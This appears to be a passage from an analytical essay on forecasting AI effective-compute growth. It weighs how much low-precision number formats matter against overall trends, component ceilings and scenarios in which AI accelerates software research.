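| Worked example | 4x | 3x | 12x | 3.3 months | 6.2 months |
| World capacity | 3.3x | 3x | 9.9x | 3.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Redwood Research | 3.5x | 4.5x | 16x | 3.0 months | 5.6 months |
| Leading companies, Ho's guess | 4x | 10x | 40x | 2.3 months | 4.2 months |
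| Leading companies, low end | 4x | 2x | 8x | 4.0 months | 7.4 months |
| Leading companies, high end | 4x | 50x | 200x | 1.6 months | 2.9 months |

The faster everything else grows, the less a new format matters. At 40x a year, the 1.5x gain from BF16 to FP4 is worth 1.3 months and the 1.1x gain from FP8 to FP4 is worth nine days. (Ho's 10x may be too high for a leading developer, since it includes distillation.)

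Redwood Research expects growth in compute to slow by perhaps 2029, as investors and chip factories reach their limits. If physical compute then grew 1.5x a year and software 2x, effective compute would grow only 3x a year. A doubling would equal 7.6 months of growth, and the mistaken extrapolation would predict milestones 14 months too early. Number formats therefore matter more in forecasts of a slowdown, such as one caused by export controls, than in forecasts of rapid growth.

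### One trend, separate components or AI-driven acceleration

The simplest method fits one smooth trend to a measure of capability or effective compute and extends it. The best argument for this method is that the total is far more uncertain than the effect of a new number format. If Ho's range for yearly software progress held for 3.5 years, the high end would be 25^3.5, or about 78,000, times the low end, while a new format changes the result by a factor of 2 at most.

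Adding components can make a forecast worse. Suppose a direct estimate of total growth has a standard error of 0.5 in natural logarithms. Summing three components with independent standard errors of 0.4 each gives a larger error of √(3 × 0.4²) = 0.69. Positively correlated errors would make the total larger still, and the component estimates may overlap, as they did in the transformer experiments described earlier. A single trend in total growth also includes improvements that a list of components might omit. Redwood Research observes that METR's time horizon rose surprisingly smoothly in 2024 and 2025, although the main source of progress was probably shifting from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

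But smooth trends sometimes break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to earlier models and testing how well it predicted scores over the following six months. On three measures, a single straight line predicted scores less well than two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed few attempts, a single line predicted best, though the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

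This result counts against extrapolating a single trend, but it doesn't support modeling number formats in detail. The break in the trend coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and a forecaster who tracked bits per weight would have missed it too.

Separate components with ceilings are more useful when the forecaster knows that one source of growth will end. If a forecast extrapolates a gain that has ended, the error grows with the length of the forecast, but a ceiling limits the error in that component. In the earlier training example, the ceiling for any format was 3.3x. Forecasters can also use components to estimate things they can't get from a single trend, such as how much a developer could still gain from its existing chips if it could not buy new ones.

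The ceilings are also uncertain, because better methods can make a smaller format worth using, as happened with 4-bit training. A forecaster can account for this with a range of ceilings. Splitting the component further is useful only if the parts have different limits or affect the result differently.

Forecasts can usefully separate efficiency from capability. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, models an acceleration that sustains itself with fixed compute and human labour. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. In the model, both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to occur, and neither can replace the other. It occurs in 49 percent of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent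 of the uncertainty about whether it does. This can be a reason to measure efficiency separately, even though any one number format contributes little.

The third treatment uses scenarios in which AI speeds up efficiency research. The evidence for considering them is now strong, since both METR and Lifland et al. conclude that AI is already accelerating progress at one leading company. The table applies all three treatments to the worked example over five years. In the last row, AI makes software efficiency grow 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, which raises growth from 3x a year to 3^1.7 = 6.5x a year.

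| Treatment | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|
| One smooth trend, fitted while developers adopt the format (14.6x a year) | 670,000x |
| Separate components, with one doubling from the format | 500,000x |
| Separate components, with faster software research | 23 million x |

The first two results differ by a factor of 1.35, which is less than a month and a half of progress. The third is 47 times as large as the second. Whether AI accelerates software research, and for how long, therefore matters far more here than how the forecaster models the number format.

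AI can make a gain from compression arrive sooner, but the gain still has a ceiling. If adoption also went 1.7 times as fast, developers would get the full doubling after 2.1 years instead of 3.5. They would then be 1.33 times ahead of the slower path, but that lead would disappear by year 3.5. AI researchers might also reduce the quality lost in 4-bit training, which would raise its net gain in the earlier example from 1.5x to 2.1x. Formats that need new circuits still have to wait for new chips.

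The size of the acceleration is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Extrapolating the acceleration also requires an assumption about whether gains get harder to find. Epoch AI explains that the usual test uses a number r, where each doubling of total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating without more compute. Published estimates of r include values above and below 1.

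Ho leans against a software-driven explosion because some algorithms bring large gains only as training runs grow, and they would not grow if compute were fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with the principle but thinks the effect is small. If companies compare algorithms every few months, as Davidson guesses, compute hardly grows between comparisons, so their estimates of progress include little of the benefit of scale. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

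For the next two or three years, a reasonable compromise is to forecast total efficiency as one trend, with a separate scenario for AI-driven acceleration. The number format then needs its own term only if it isn't already counted in the unit of physical compute. Over longer periods, or if other growth slows, adding a component with a ceiling is worth the extra parameter.
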